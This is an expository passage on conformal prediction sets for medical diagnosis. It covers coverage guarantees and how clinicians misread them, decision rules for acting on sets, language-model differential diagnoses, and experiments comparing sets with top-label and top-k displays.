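Eye2Gene, the system for inherited retinal diseases mentioned earlier, provides a medical example of such sets. A fault in a single gene usually causes these diseases, and the system chooses among 63 genes. It averages the outputs of 15 neural networks trained on data from 2,451 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. When eight ophthalmologists each named five candidate genes for each of 50 patients, using one image per patient, they included the right gene 29.5% of the time on average. Eye2Gene included it 76% of the time on the same images.

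*Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* reports prediction sets calibrated on 677 Moorfields patients whose scans had not been used to train the networks. With a coverage target of 90%, the sets contained the right gene for 90.5% of test patients and averaged 8.1 genes. Fixed lists of five genes contained the right gene for 83.9%.

Cutting 63 candidate genes to about eight can help here because the next step is usually a genetic test, or the interpretation of one that found several suspicious variants. Eight would be a long list for a doctor who had to choose a treatment. The team compared three conformal methods and chose the one with the smallest average sets. That is a reasonable first criterion, but the ImageNet results show that a method with small sets on average can still have poor coverage in its largest sets.

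The 90.5% coverage also applies only to patients whose disease is caused by one of the 63 genes Eye2Gene can predict, which was true of everyone in the test data. Researchers have linked about 281 genes to these diseases, although the 63 account for over 90% of genetically diagnosed cases in European populations. If one patient in ten had a gene outside the 63, the sets would contain the right gene for only about 81% of patients, because changing the threshold can't add a gene that the classifier doesn't include.

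### When a language model writes the diagnoses

The basic algorithm needs a probability for the true diagnosis in step 2 and for every candidate in step 4, but a language model's free text doesn't provide these in usable form. Even when the probability of each word is available, the model splits its probability among different wordings of the same diagnosis, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as separate answers.

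The usual substitute is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. This is straightforward when the options are fixed. *Mind the Gap* (2025) used the method on medical multiple-choice questions with a 90% coverage target. On questions about diagnosis, three open 70-billion-parameter models reached coverage of 85.2%, 89.7% and 95.3%, with sets averaging between 1.09 and 1.44 options. The target applied to all the questions together, so coverage on one type of question could fall below 90%.

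When answers are free text, the software must first group those that mean the same thing. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) converts each answer into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning. The first answer starts a group, every answer with a similar enough vector joins it, and the process repeats with the remaining answers. The method then ranks the groups by size and represents each by its most frequent wording. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) tests language models on the 302 difficult cases from the AMIE study. It instead maps each diagnosis to an entry in the Unified Medical Language System, a standard catalogue of medical concepts, so that abbreviations and synonyms count as one diagnosis. A catalogue seems safer for medicine, since two diseases with similar names may need different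 treatments.

Grouping can't help if the right diagnosis isn't in the model's list. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, GPT-4's lists of up to ten diagnoses contained the correct one in 86.7% of 392 published cases, so no method of trimming them could have reached 90% coverage on those cases. The figures were 68.6% for Bard and 54.6% for LLaMA2. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

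The method of Li and colleagues, which estimates the lowest error rate that sampling allows, deals with this problem openly. Once that minimum is known, the remaining steps resemble split conformal prediction:

1. Sample a fixed number of answers to each calibration question, and give each answer a reliability score between 0 and 1. The score is higher when the model was more certain of the wording, when the answer resembles the other samples, and when many samples share its meaning.
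2. For a given cut-off, keep the answers that score at least that much. Count a miss for each question where none of the kept answers matches the true one in meaning.
3. Choose the strictest cut-off for which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, and apply it to new questions.

The added 1 conservatively counts the new question as a miss. In the earlier example, 150 of the 999 calibration questions have no acceptable answer among the samples. At α = 0.20, the rule allows 199 misses. Those 150 questions are already misses, so the cut-off can discard all the acceptable answers to at most 49 more. Even if the cut-off adds no misses, α must be at least 151/1,000, or 0.151.

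Li and colleagues tested the method with five language models on six datasets, which included medical and financial questions. Coverage on the test questions met the target whenever the target was achievable, and removing duplicate answers made the sets smaller. The guarantee depends on the software used to check whether two answers match. If that software counted "type 1 diabetes" as a match for "type 2 diabetes", a set containing only the wrong type could count as covering the correct diagnosis, and the measured coverage would mislead a doctor.

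*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates how much probability lies on answers not yet sampled. It builds on the Good–Turing estimator, which takes this probability to be roughly the share of samples whose answer occurred exactly once. If 5 of 20 samples gave a diagnosis that occurred only once, roughly a quarter of the probability probably lies on diagnoses not yet sampled, so more sampling is worthwhile. If every diagnosis has come up several times, further samples are unlikely to produce a new one.

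A designer can also keep the fixed list and use the language model only to write guidance. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) first uses a calibrated threshold to select a set of possible findings for a medical image. The threshold limits the average share of a patient's true findings that the set misses. A model that handles both images and text then writes guidance for the clinician from the image and the set. The limit applies to the set, so the guidance could still leave out a finding that the set includes.

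## What should a clinician conclude from a set?

Suppose a doctor sees the set {pneumonia, pulmonary embolism} on a screen, with the words "90% coverage" beside it. Coverage does not imply that this patient has a 90% chance of having one of the two, that the two are about equally likely, or that the software has excluded everything else, though a doctor could easily draw all three conclusions. A doctor who reads the set correctly still has to decide what to do, and how well the set helps with that decision depends on what the doctor wants to avoid.

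### Misreadings of coverage

In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman (2024) lists four misconceptions she found in papers on medical uses. The first is that conformal prediction measures uncertainty for the individual. Her example is a *Nature Medicine* commentary that stressed each patient's uniqueness and called the method a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". The guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average across patients, so the screen doesn't show how likely the set is to be right for patients like this one. The confusion is understandable because the software builds each set from the patient's own data.

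Singletons are especially easy to over-trust. When there are only two possible labels, a set that contains both can't be wrong, so every miss occurs among the other patients. If 400 of 1,000 patients get both labels and coverage is exactly 90%, all 100 misses occur among the remaining 600. If those 600 all have singletons, the singletons are right only 83% of the time. In the lung cancer prototype of Yaseen and colleagues, the model with third-week measurements reached 81% coverage, but its singletons were right only 78% of the time. A reader commenting on an earlier post, Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024), warned that people will assume singletons are right at least as often as the stated coverage rate. Hullman agreed this was a risk and suggested that software could withhold singletons or very small sets.

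With more than two labels, sets that list several diagnoses can also miss the correct one. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) points out that sets could reach 90% coverage by covering only the straightforward cases, which would make them useless for the difficult cases, where clinicians most need them.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital may calibrate only once. With 99 calibration patients and a 90% target, the real coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it could easily be 87% or 93%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that people may overlook how much the guarantee depends on repeated recalibration or a large calibration set.

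The score that decides which diagnoses enter the set measures how badly a candidate diagnosis fits the model's output for that patient. Some papers describe it as a measure of how unusual the patient is, which Hullman lists as another misconception. A set with only one diagnosis is therefore no evidence that the model has seen similar patients before. Hullman also warns against dismissing all conformal prediction because the simplest version guarantees coverage only on average. Some versions aim for a chosen coverage for each diagnosis or each group of patients.

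Diagnoses in the same set may not be equally likely. The set includes each diagnosis whose probability passes a threshold, but it doesn't show by how much. With the minimum probability of 0.15 from the earlier worked example, {pneumonia, pulmonary embolism} could come from probabilities of 0.80 and 0.18, or from 0.50 and 0.48.

A diagnosis outside the set can still be correct. In the earlier example, Patient C's set contained only one diagnosis, but the classifier gave the omitted diagnoses a combined probability of 40%. As with the stroke scans, how strongly an omission counts against a disease depends on how often the sets leave out that disease when patients have it.

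A doctor can conclude fairly little from a prediction set. In the comments on the medical essay, a reader suggested that an undecided result means the model can't classify this case at the desired level of accuracy. Hullman thought that interpretation was fine, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the true probability for this patient is known.

### Two patients with the same set

Suppose two patients both have the set {pneumonia, pulmonary embolism}. The first has a 0.80 probability of pneumonia and a 0.18 probability of embolism, the second has 0.50 and 0.48, and these probabilities are calibrated. A scan for embolism counts as 30 units of harm, including expense, radiation and delay, and a missed embolism counts as 100. For simplicity, assume that the scan finds every embolism and that a detected embolism adds no further harm.

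If the probability of embolism is p, not scanning costs 100p on average and scanning costs 30, so scanning is better when p is above 0.30. Not scanning costs 18 on average for the first patient and 48 for the second, so a doctor who knows the probabilities should scan only the second, at a total cost of 18 + 30 = 48. A doctor who sees only the two identical sets has no basis for treating the patients differently, and the total cost is 60 if both are scanned or 66 if neither is.

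Hullman and colleagues make this argument in general form for a risk-neutral decision maker, who wants the lowest average loss. With calibrated probabilities, this person can choose an action by multiplying each possible loss by its probability. A prediction set is compatible with many different probabilities, which may call for different actions, so the doctor needs a further assumption to determine how best to use it.

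They then describe several strategies people may follow instead. One is verification, in which the doctor makes a diagnosis first and reconsiders only if the set omits it. A doctor who suspected pneumonia in both patients would find it in both sets and order no scans.

Another strategy is for the doctor to consider only the diagnoses in the set. Suppose the doctor's own estimate for a patient was 50% pneumonia, 25% embolism and 25% heart failure. At 25%, embolism is too unlikely to justify a scan. If the doctor drops heart failure because it isn't in the set and rescales the other two so they total 100%, embolism rises to 33% and the doctor orders the scan.

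A doctor might also split the probability evenly among the diagnoses in the set. This gives embolism 50% and leads to a scan for both patients. But adding two more diagnoses would reduce embolism to 25% and cancel the scan, even if the model's probability of embolism had not changed. Finally, a doctor can prepare for the worst diagnosis in the set. The worst result is a loss of 100 without a scan and 30 with one, so both patients get scans.

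Experiments are needed to find out which strategies people actually use. *Evaluating the utility of conformal prediction sets for AI-advised image labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found that the benefit of sets depended on the difficulty of the images. The cost calculation also leaves out a possible benefit. Hullman suggests that a set might help a hurried doctor recognise a relevant condition they would otherwise have overlooked, though irrelevant labels could also distract them.

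### Limits of calibrated probabilities

The comparison above favours probabilities partly because it assumes that the doctor knows nothing beyond the model's output. In *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions*, Hullman (2024) points out that standard results about calibration make the same assumption. The assumption is odd for medicine, where doctors are usually kept involved because they may have knowledge that the model lacks.

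Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 0.18 probability of embolism and 18 of them have one, so the model is calibrated for this group. But 20 of the patients have a swollen calf, a possible sign of a clot, which the model has no data on. If 10 of those 20 have an embolism, their probability is 50% and they should get a scan. The other 80 patients have 8 embolisms, or 10%, and should not. A doctor who relied only on the 0.18 would scan nobody. Examining the leg helps, but the doctor would still have to guess how far to move from 0.18, because the model's output doesn't include a way to combine it with other findings.

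Calibrated probabilities are also averages over groups of patients. Two calibrated models can give the same patient different probabilities, and a model that gave every patient the clinic's overall rate of embolism would be calibrated but couldn't distinguish patients who have an embolism from those who don't. Hullman notes that doctors may have to defend individual decisions, legally as well as medically, and calibration doesn't show that any particular decision was good.

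Calibrated probabilities are also hard to obtain when there are many possible diagnoses. Full calibration means that each disease occurs as often as predicted among all patients who receive the same list of probabilities. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that the amount of data needed to achieve this grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

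They also prove that a weaker condition, decision calibration, can be enough. It requires the probabilities to be right on average within each group of patients for whom they lead to the same action. The embolism example has two such groups, patients who would be scanned and patients who would not. If the average probability of embolism in the unscanned group is 0.12, then 12% of those patients should have one, and the probabilities should match in the same way for the scanned group. When this condition holds, acting as if the probabilities were correct gives the best worst-case average result over every situation compatible with the condition. This weakens the case for replacing probabilities with sets merely because full calibration is impractical. However, the designer needs to know how the doctor weighs the harms of scanning against those of missing an embolism, since this determines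 the groups. The experiments used two regression datasets rather than diagnoses.

### When a set is the right summary

Eight months earlier, the same four researchers had reached a result in favour of sets in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025). It applies to a different decision maker, one who wants to limit bad outcomes rather than do best on average. This decision maker wants a lower bound on how good each patient's outcome will be, and the bound must hold for at least a share 1 − α of patients. The aim is to make the average bound as high as possible. In finance, such a bound is called value at risk.

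Write u(a, y) for the utility, or benefit, of taking action a when the true diagnosis is y. For a prediction set C, the team's max-min rule chooses

the action a that maximises min u(a, y) over all y in C.

In words, the doctor finds the worst result that each action could have among the diagnoses in the set, then takes the action whose worst result is best. Kiyani and colleagues illustrate the rule with chest X-rays and these utilities:

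| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

For the set {pneumonia, COVID-19}, the lowest possible utilities are 0 for no action, 3 for antibiotics, 3 for quarantine and 7 for additional testing, so the rule recommends testing. If the set contains the true condition, testing will have a utility of at least 7. The sets contain the true condition for at least 1 − α of patients on average, so the recommended action will achieve its calculated minimum utility at least that often.

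The proof that this rule is optimal requires α to be below 0.5, which is true of any sensible medical target. It also assumes that the decision maker knows the utilities but nothing about the diagnosis except the set and its coverage. Under these conditions, no other rule based on the sets has a better worst case across all populations in which the sets have the stated coverage.

A second theorem shows that someone who knew the true probabilities for every patient could do no better, by this standard, than someone who applied the max-min rule to well-designed sets. So a set can give this decision maker all the information they need. But the designer has to use the utilities to build the sets, which ordinary conformal methods don't do.

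In the X-ray experiment, acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility, but it led to no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. With sets designed for the max-min rule and α = 0.02, that share fell below 10%, while average utility fell by less than 5%.

The table of utilities explains much of this difference. Suppose a patient is either normal or has COVID-19. Testing a healthy patient loses 6 points, and missing an infection loses only 8 compared with testing, so testing has the higher expected utility only when the probability of COVID-19 is above 43%. If missing COVID-19 is a critical mistake, these utilities understate how bad it is, and a doctor who used more realistic ones would test more patients given the same probabilities.

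With this table, the rule leads to additional testing for any set of two or more conditions, whatever the conditions are. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) report a later experiment on the same X-ray collection, with α = 0.05, in which sets designed for the max-min rule contained 3.25 of the four conditions on average. At least three quarters of those sets must therefore have contained two or more conditions. Under the utilities above, all those patients would go for further tests, which is safe but of limited help to a busy department.

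### Counting the diagnoses outside the set

The max-min rule ignores everything outside the set, however dangerous it is. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct this for a decision maker who wants a low average cost but has only a set to work with. For each action, they calculate the highest average cost that is compatible with the coverage:

worst cost inside the set + α × (worst cost outside − worst cost inside).

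The second term counts only if the worst cost outside is larger. The doctor then chooses the action with the lowest total.

Suppose a patient's set is {pneumonia}, α is 0.10, and embolism is the worst diagnosis outside the set. With the losses from before, going without a scan has a loss of 0 if the patient has pneumonia and 100 if the patient has an embolism, so its total is 0 + 0.10 × 100 = 10. A scan has a loss of 30 either way, so the doctor should not order one. If the loss from a missed embolism were 1,000, the total without a scan would be 100 and the doctor should order one, even though embolism isn't in the set. Under the max-min rule, the doctor would not order a scan in either case, because the set contains only pneumonia.

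Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with the original costs and then with costs ten times higher for the most serious mismatches, such as no action for a patient with pneumonia. With the higher costs, the max-min method did much worse as α grew. Their own method almost eliminated critical mistakes, and its average cost came close to that of acting on calibrated probabilities. Acting on probabilities therefore did well on average cost when the costs reflected the seriousness of a missed disease.

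They derive their rule by assuming that the set has 90% coverage for each individual patient, which is the first misreading described above. They state this assumption openly and make it to obtain a simple formula, and their experiments use sets with ordinary marginal coverage. The assumption could still matter in clinical practice. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for only 60% of patients like this one, the multiplier should be 0.40 rather than 0.10. Going without a scan would then carry a loss of up to 40 in the original example, so the doctor should order the scan.

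### Do the assumptions fit clinical practice?

Clinicians commonly guard against the worst case when a missed disease could kill and the test is cheap and safe. This is harder to defend as a general policy. Under the max-min rule, every patient whose set contains embolism would get a scan, including the first patient above, for whom the scan's harms outweigh its benefits on average.

The assumption that coverage is the doctor's only information fits an automated system better than a clinic. A doctor has usually heard the history and examined the patient, and the software that produced the set also has scores it could display. The assumption that utilities are known is also strong. Kiyani and colleagues built their table with help from AI and acknowledge that utilities may be hard to define in some settings. Patients could reasonably disagree about how many unnecessary scans are worth one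 detected embolism.

The floor on results also holds only on average across patients, and it may fail for the riskiest action. Suppose the rule recommends surgery for 50 of 1,000 patients. If the sets are right for 30 of those 50 and for 870 of the other 950, overall coverage is 90%, but the floor is guaranteed for only 60% of the patients recommended surgery. Zhu and colleagues therefore require the chosen coverage within each group of patients who receive the same recommendation. On the chest X-rays, only their method achieved this for every action, among those tested. Average set size rose only from 3.25 to 3.37, but the sets were already close to the maximum of four.

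Zheng and Jin (2026) show in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* that the earlier theory doesn't directly apply to choosing a treatment. Whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on what the doctor does next, but the patient's response to treatment depends on which treatment the doctor gives. The software therefore needs a separate set of likely outcomes for each treatment, and 90% coverage for each set is not enough to justify the max-min rule.

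The reason is that the rule favours treatments whose sets look good, and some look good because they wrongly omit a bad outcome. Suppose drug A's sets omit a bad outcome that the drug would lead to in 10 of 100 patients, and drug B's sets do the same for a different 10. Each drug's sets have 90% coverage. If the rule chooses the drug with the faulty set each time, 20 patients receive a drug whose set omits their actual outcome, and coverage for the chosen treatments falls to 80%. Zheng and Jin instead require 90% coverage for the outcome of whichever treatment the rule selects. Their method achieved this in simulations and an email-marketing experiment, but they did not test it on medical treatments.

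## Do prediction sets improve decisions in controlled experiments?

The most direct evidence on whether people decide better with prediction sets comes from two experiments published in 2024. Both recruited members of the public online to label photographs and short texts, so neither involved clinicians or medical cases. Both teams preregistered their experiments. In one experiment, people were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists of three labels. In the other, sets were on average no better than a single label for ordinary photographs, and were better only when the photographs were badly corrupted.

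### Short sets against lists of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on three tasks. In the first, participants saw a household object from an awkward angle for 0.22 seconds and chose its name from 20 options. In the second, they read a Reddit comment and chose among 10 emotions. In the third, they read a Wikipedia sentence with one name highlighted and chose among 20 categories, such as athlete or political party. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels and 50 saw a prediction set.

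The sets came from RAPS, the regularised method described earlier. To make the comparison fair, the team set α to the rate at which the top-3 lists omitted the right label on the calibration cases. For emotions this rate was 8.5%, so the sets had a coverage target of 91.5%. The lists and sets therefore contained the right label about equally often, but every list had three labels, while the sets averaged between 1.68 and 2.49. Participants saw no scores or ranking with either.

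Participants in the emotion task read on screen, "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the labels shown. This is a stronger claim than marginal coverage supports, and a commercial product might well use similar wording.

The team reported differences in accuracy as effect sizes, which divide the gap between two group averages by the typical spread among participants. On the emotion task, people with prediction sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with top-3 lists. Dividing this gap of 3.7 percentage points by the spread of about 9 points gives an effect size of 0.4.

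| Task | Average set size | Top-3 over no help | Sets over no help | Sets over top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the difference of 0.3. The team departed from its plan by replacing a dataset that turned out to contain many non-English texts and by using a simpler statistical test. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only differences in the expected direction. If the p-values are doubled to correct for this, the advantage of sets over lists is still significant on all three tasks.

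The sets were shorter than the lists on average, and only the sets' length indicated how unsure the model was. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Sets helped most when they contained only one label, so much of the benefit may come from cases in which the system gave a single confident answer. The benefit usually claimed for sets in medicine is different, namely that they will help with ambiguous patients.

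No group saw only the model's top label, so the experiment doesn't show whether sets are better than the single label that conventional software reports. The model's accuracy gives some reason to doubt that they are. Its top label was right for 67.2% of the Reddit comments, compared with 59.1% for people with sets. The model was also more accurate than people with sets on names. People did better than the model only on objects, where they did so even without help.

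Two further tests, which the team added after seeing the main results, suggest what makes a set useful. In one, 50 new participants did the emotion task with sets that averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, at the same coverage target. Their accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% in the earlier group. The 2.2-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.8, so it could easily be chance. A real effect is plausible, though, because the less refined method used for the new group produced fewer single-label sets, while people did about equally well in both groups at any given set size.

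In the other test, the team replaced the object-recognition model, whose top label was right 83.3% of the time, with one that was right 61.1% of the time. People shown prediction sets benefited much more from the better model than people shown top-3 lists did. A better model produces more sets with only one label, whereas a top-3 list has three labels even when the model is confident.

Participants could choose labels outside the set or list. With sets, they chose a label from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. With top-3 lists, they chose from the list 97%, 94% and 99% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying length of sets may help people see when to trust the model. The evidence for this is weak, because the rates for sets and lists differ by at most two points. For emotions, the lists contained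 the right label for 94.4% of the test comments, so choosing from them 94% of the time was not over-reliance. An overall rate that matches coverage also doesn't show that people chose outside the set when it lacked the right label.

Sets made people clearly faster on only one of the three tasks, the name task, with an effect size of 0.9 against both no help and top-3 lists. Differences in time on the other two tasks were not statistically significant, and on the emotion task the group with no help was fastest. Reading a set takes time, which can cancel out the time saved by considering fewer labels.

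### A thousand possible labels

Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose among many more labels, the 1,000 in ImageNet. They recruited 600 adults in the United States and analysed data from 599, in four groups of about 150. One group saw no predictions, one saw the model's top label with its score, and one saw the top ten labels with their scores. The last group saw a RAPS set with a coverage target of 95%, sorted by the model's confidence but without scores. Everyone could also search for a label by keyword or browse a tree of categories. Each person labelled 16 photographs and earned a fixed $4 plus 25 cents for each correct answer.

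Four of the 16 photographs were ordinary ones like those the model had learned from. The team had corrupted the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost effects to imitate distribution shift. Half of each kind were easy for the model, meaning it gave the right label a score of about 0.49 or more, and half were hard. Within each of these groups, half the photographs had relatively small prediction sets and half had relatively large ones.

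For ordinary photographs, the small sets averaged 2.6 labels when the photograph was easy and 8 when it was hard, while the large sets averaged 19.5 and about 51. The paper's text mistakenly gives 2.6 and 19.5 as the averages for hard photographs, but its table of photographs is correct. The blog post *conformal prediction and people* (2024), by Hullman, one of the paper's authors, agrees with the table, giving combined averages of about 11 labels for easy photographs and 30 for hard ones.

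Predictions raised average accuracy from 41% to 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten labels and 66% with prediction sets. Sets had a small advantage overall because three quarters of the photographs were corrupted. On corrupted photographs, accuracy was 63% with sets and 59% with either the top label or the top ten. On ordinary ones, it was 73% with sets, 74% with the top label and 76% with the top ten. If three quarters of the photographs had been ordinary, average accuracy would have been slightly higher with the top ten than with sets or the top label.

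The differences are larger for some kinds of photograph. This table shows the team's estimates of percentage accuracy, with the share of displays that contained the right label in brackets.

| Photographs | Average set size | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6 (40) | 64.5 (100) | 74.2 (90) |
| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 89.6 (100) | 85.7 (100) | 79.5 (100) |
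| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9 (0) | 36.3 (60) | 45.1 (90) |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9 (10) | 30.1 (20) | 51.1 (90) |

These sets made people more accurate when the top label was wrong and less accurate when it was right. On hard corrupted photographs with smaller sets, the top label was always wrong, and people shown the sets were 28 points more accurate than people shown only that label. On easy corrupted photographs, the top label was always right, and people shown the sets were 10 points less accurate.

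The value of showing sets therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. Sets raised accuracy by about 19 points on average across the two kinds of hard corrupted photograph. With that gain and a 10-point loss on easy cases, sets raise overall accuracy only when more than about a third of cases are hard. A diagnostic classifier that is right for 88% of patients would have far fewer hard cases than that, so clinicians who behaved like these participants would give more correct answers with a single label. But this calculation counts all errors equally, and a hospital might accept several extra harmless errors to avoid missing one melanoma.

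Long sets were less useful on ordinary photographs. On the hard ones, people using sets were 74.2% accurate when the sets averaged 8 labels but 52.8% accurate when the sets averaged about 51. Zhang and colleagues suspect that reading so many labels overloaded people. The photographs with larger sets may also have been harder for people to recognise, which could explain the difference.

Poor predictions could make people less accurate than no predictions at all. On the hard corrupted photographs with larger sets, people without predictions were right 52.2% of the time. People shown prediction sets, which averaged 91 labels, did about as well, while those shown the top label or the top ten did much worse. These photographs were harder for the model than for people, and the list of ten, which usually omitted the right label, seems to have misled the people who saw it.

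People sometimes chose a wrong label even when the right one was shown. When they mislabelled ordinary photographs, the right label had been on screen 60% of the time for people with prediction sets and 80% of the time for people with top-10 lists. The top-10 lists omitted the right label less often, so fewer of the errors could be due to its absence. The difference therefore doesn't show that the right label was easier to find in a set.

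People who saw several labels seldom chose an answer outside them. On ordinary photographs, 90% of people shown prediction sets and 95% of people shown top-10 lists chose every answer from the labels displayed, compared with 39% of people shown one label. This was usually sensible because the sets and lists nearly always contained the right label. It would be riskier if sets often omitted the right diagnosis.

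Zhang and colleagues found no time savings either. All four groups took about 20 minutes on average, and people with prediction sets or top-10 lists took slightly longer than people who saw one label or none.

The results for corrupted photographs probably make the sets look more useful than they are. Across all the corrupted photographs the team had prepared, the sets contained the right label about 80% of the time and the top-10 lists 70%. Among the 40 the team selected for the experiment, the figures were 95% and 70%, so the sets had a larger advantage than they would have had in a random sample. Hullman acknowledges that the team would ideally have tested cases in which the coverage guarantee was false. The experiment therefore shows how people use sets that distribution shift has made longer but that still reach their coverage target, not how they use sets that fall well short of it.

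### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the length of the sets. Cresswell and colleagues compared lists of three labels with sets that averaged at most 2.5 labels on every task. Zhang and colleagues compared lists of ten with sets that averaged about 20 labels on ordinary photographs. When their sets had fewer than ten labels on hard ordinary photographs, the sets did about 10 points better than the lists, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. This is consistent with Cresswell and colleagues' result.

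The sets were so long partly because the model had 1,000 labels to choose from, and partly because the team deliberately included many photographs with large sets to study the effect of size. More than half of the 25,000 ordinary photographs it selected from had sets with at most one label. A random sample would have included far more single-label sets, which were the most helpful sets in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues.

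The number of possible labels also affects how much a display helps. With 10 or 20 options, participants can read them all, and a set only has to narrow the choice. With 1,000, many people won't know the exact name of what they see, so even a wrong suggestion can lead them to the right part of the list. On ordinary photographs that were hard to label and had smaller prediction sets, people who saw only the top label were right about as often as people who saw no predictions, but their wrong answers were closer to the right label in the tree of categories. Wrong answers that are close in this sense could be of little use in medicine.

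Showing scores may also matter. Cresswell and colleagues hid them from everyone, which isolates the effect of the labels. Zhang and colleagues showed scores to people given one or ten labels but not to people given sets. On the easy corrupted photographs with smaller sets, the sets averaged 5 labels and always contained the right one, as the lists of ten did, yet people did better with the lists. Neither length nor coverage can explain this, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores helped people find the right label. If so, adding scores to the sets might have removed some of their disadvantage, but neither team tested this.

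Cresswell and colleagues gave lists and sets the same coverage to test whether sets are a better way to present equally reliable advice, whereas Zhang and colleagues let coverage differ, as it would in practice if a set replaced a top-10 list. On hard corrupted photographs, the sets contained the right label 90% of the time and the top-10 lists 60% or 20%, so the higher accuracy with sets could be due entirely to their better coverage rather than their format. Only Zhang and colleagues compared sets with a single label, which is the more important comparison for most diagnostic software.

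Participants in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues also had more opportunity to learn how far to trust the model than doctors would in a clinic. They completed 20 practice cases, followed by 50 or 100 more, and saw the right answer after each one. In a clinic, the right answer may arrive weeks later or never, so doctors would find it harder to learn how much to trust a set that lists one diagnosis or many.

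A medical system could resemble either experiment. A classifier that chooses among four types of skin lesion would produce short sets, as in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues. The sets for inherited eye disease described earlier, which average about 8 of 63 genes, are closer in length to those that did well on hard ordinary photographs. In both cases, the user would be a specialist who knows more about the subject than these participants knew about theirs. Hullman writes that she would rather have studied a medical decision, but that access to physicians is hard to get.

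### Smaller and later studies

An earlier experiment shows that people can value prediction sets without becoming more accurate. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) showed 18 small photographs to 30 people. Half saw the model's top label and half saw a RAPS set with a 90% coverage target. Both groups were 76% accurate, but people with sets rated the predictions as more useful and reported more trust in the model, averaging 8.0 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 5.9 in the other group.

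With 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. But the choice of photographs favoured the sets, because the team deliberately picked 6 of the 18 as cases where the top label was wrong and the set contained the right one. The result doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that sets improve the performance of people working with AI compared with the top label alone.

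A second experiment by Babbar and colleagues, with 60 new participants and 15 photographs, compared ordinary RAPS sets with a modified system that gave smaller sets for 12 photographs and no sets for the other 3. Accuracy was 67% with the ordinary sets and 76% with the modified system. Here, too, the choice of photographs favoured one side, because the ordinary sets omitted the right label for the 3 photographs that the modified system left to people. People shown the ordinary sets for those 3 chose a wrong label from the set about 93% of the time. For the other 12, both kinds of set contained the right label. Accuracy on these was 88% with the smaller sets and 81% with the ordinary ones, a difference just short of statistical significance.

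Greater trust was not matched by greater perceived value in the larger experiment. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay for the same display on another 16 photographs. They offered an average of $1.78 for sets, $1.84 for top-10 lists and $1.70 for the top label. The displays had raised earnings by less than a dollar, so all three groups overestimated the displays' value.

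Neither of the 2024 experiments appears to have been directly replicated by an independent team. The closest later study, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), comes from largely the same team as the first experiment. It recruited 600 members of the public for three new tasks: judging a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, judging occupation from a short biography, and recognising the emotion in a voice recording. Some participants had no help, and others saw one of three kinds of prediction set, all with a target coverage of about 90%.

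Ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a correct answer by about 35% for voices and by 46% to 63% for biographies. A 50% increase in the odds would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to 69%. The gains for photographs were smaller and mostly not statistically significant, and the benefit was unequal across groups of people. The study had no group that received fixed lists or single labels, so it supports the claim that sets are better than no help but does not repeat the comparison with top-3 lists.

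One of the three kinds of set had no conformal guarantee. The team set its cut-off by adjusting the average set size until coverage was about right on held-out data. These sets also varied in length with the model's uncertainty, and they helped people about as much as the conformal ones did. This suggests that people benefit from what the sets contain and how long they are, whether or not coverage is guaranteed. The guarantee could still be valuable to a hospital deciding whether a system is reliable enough to use.

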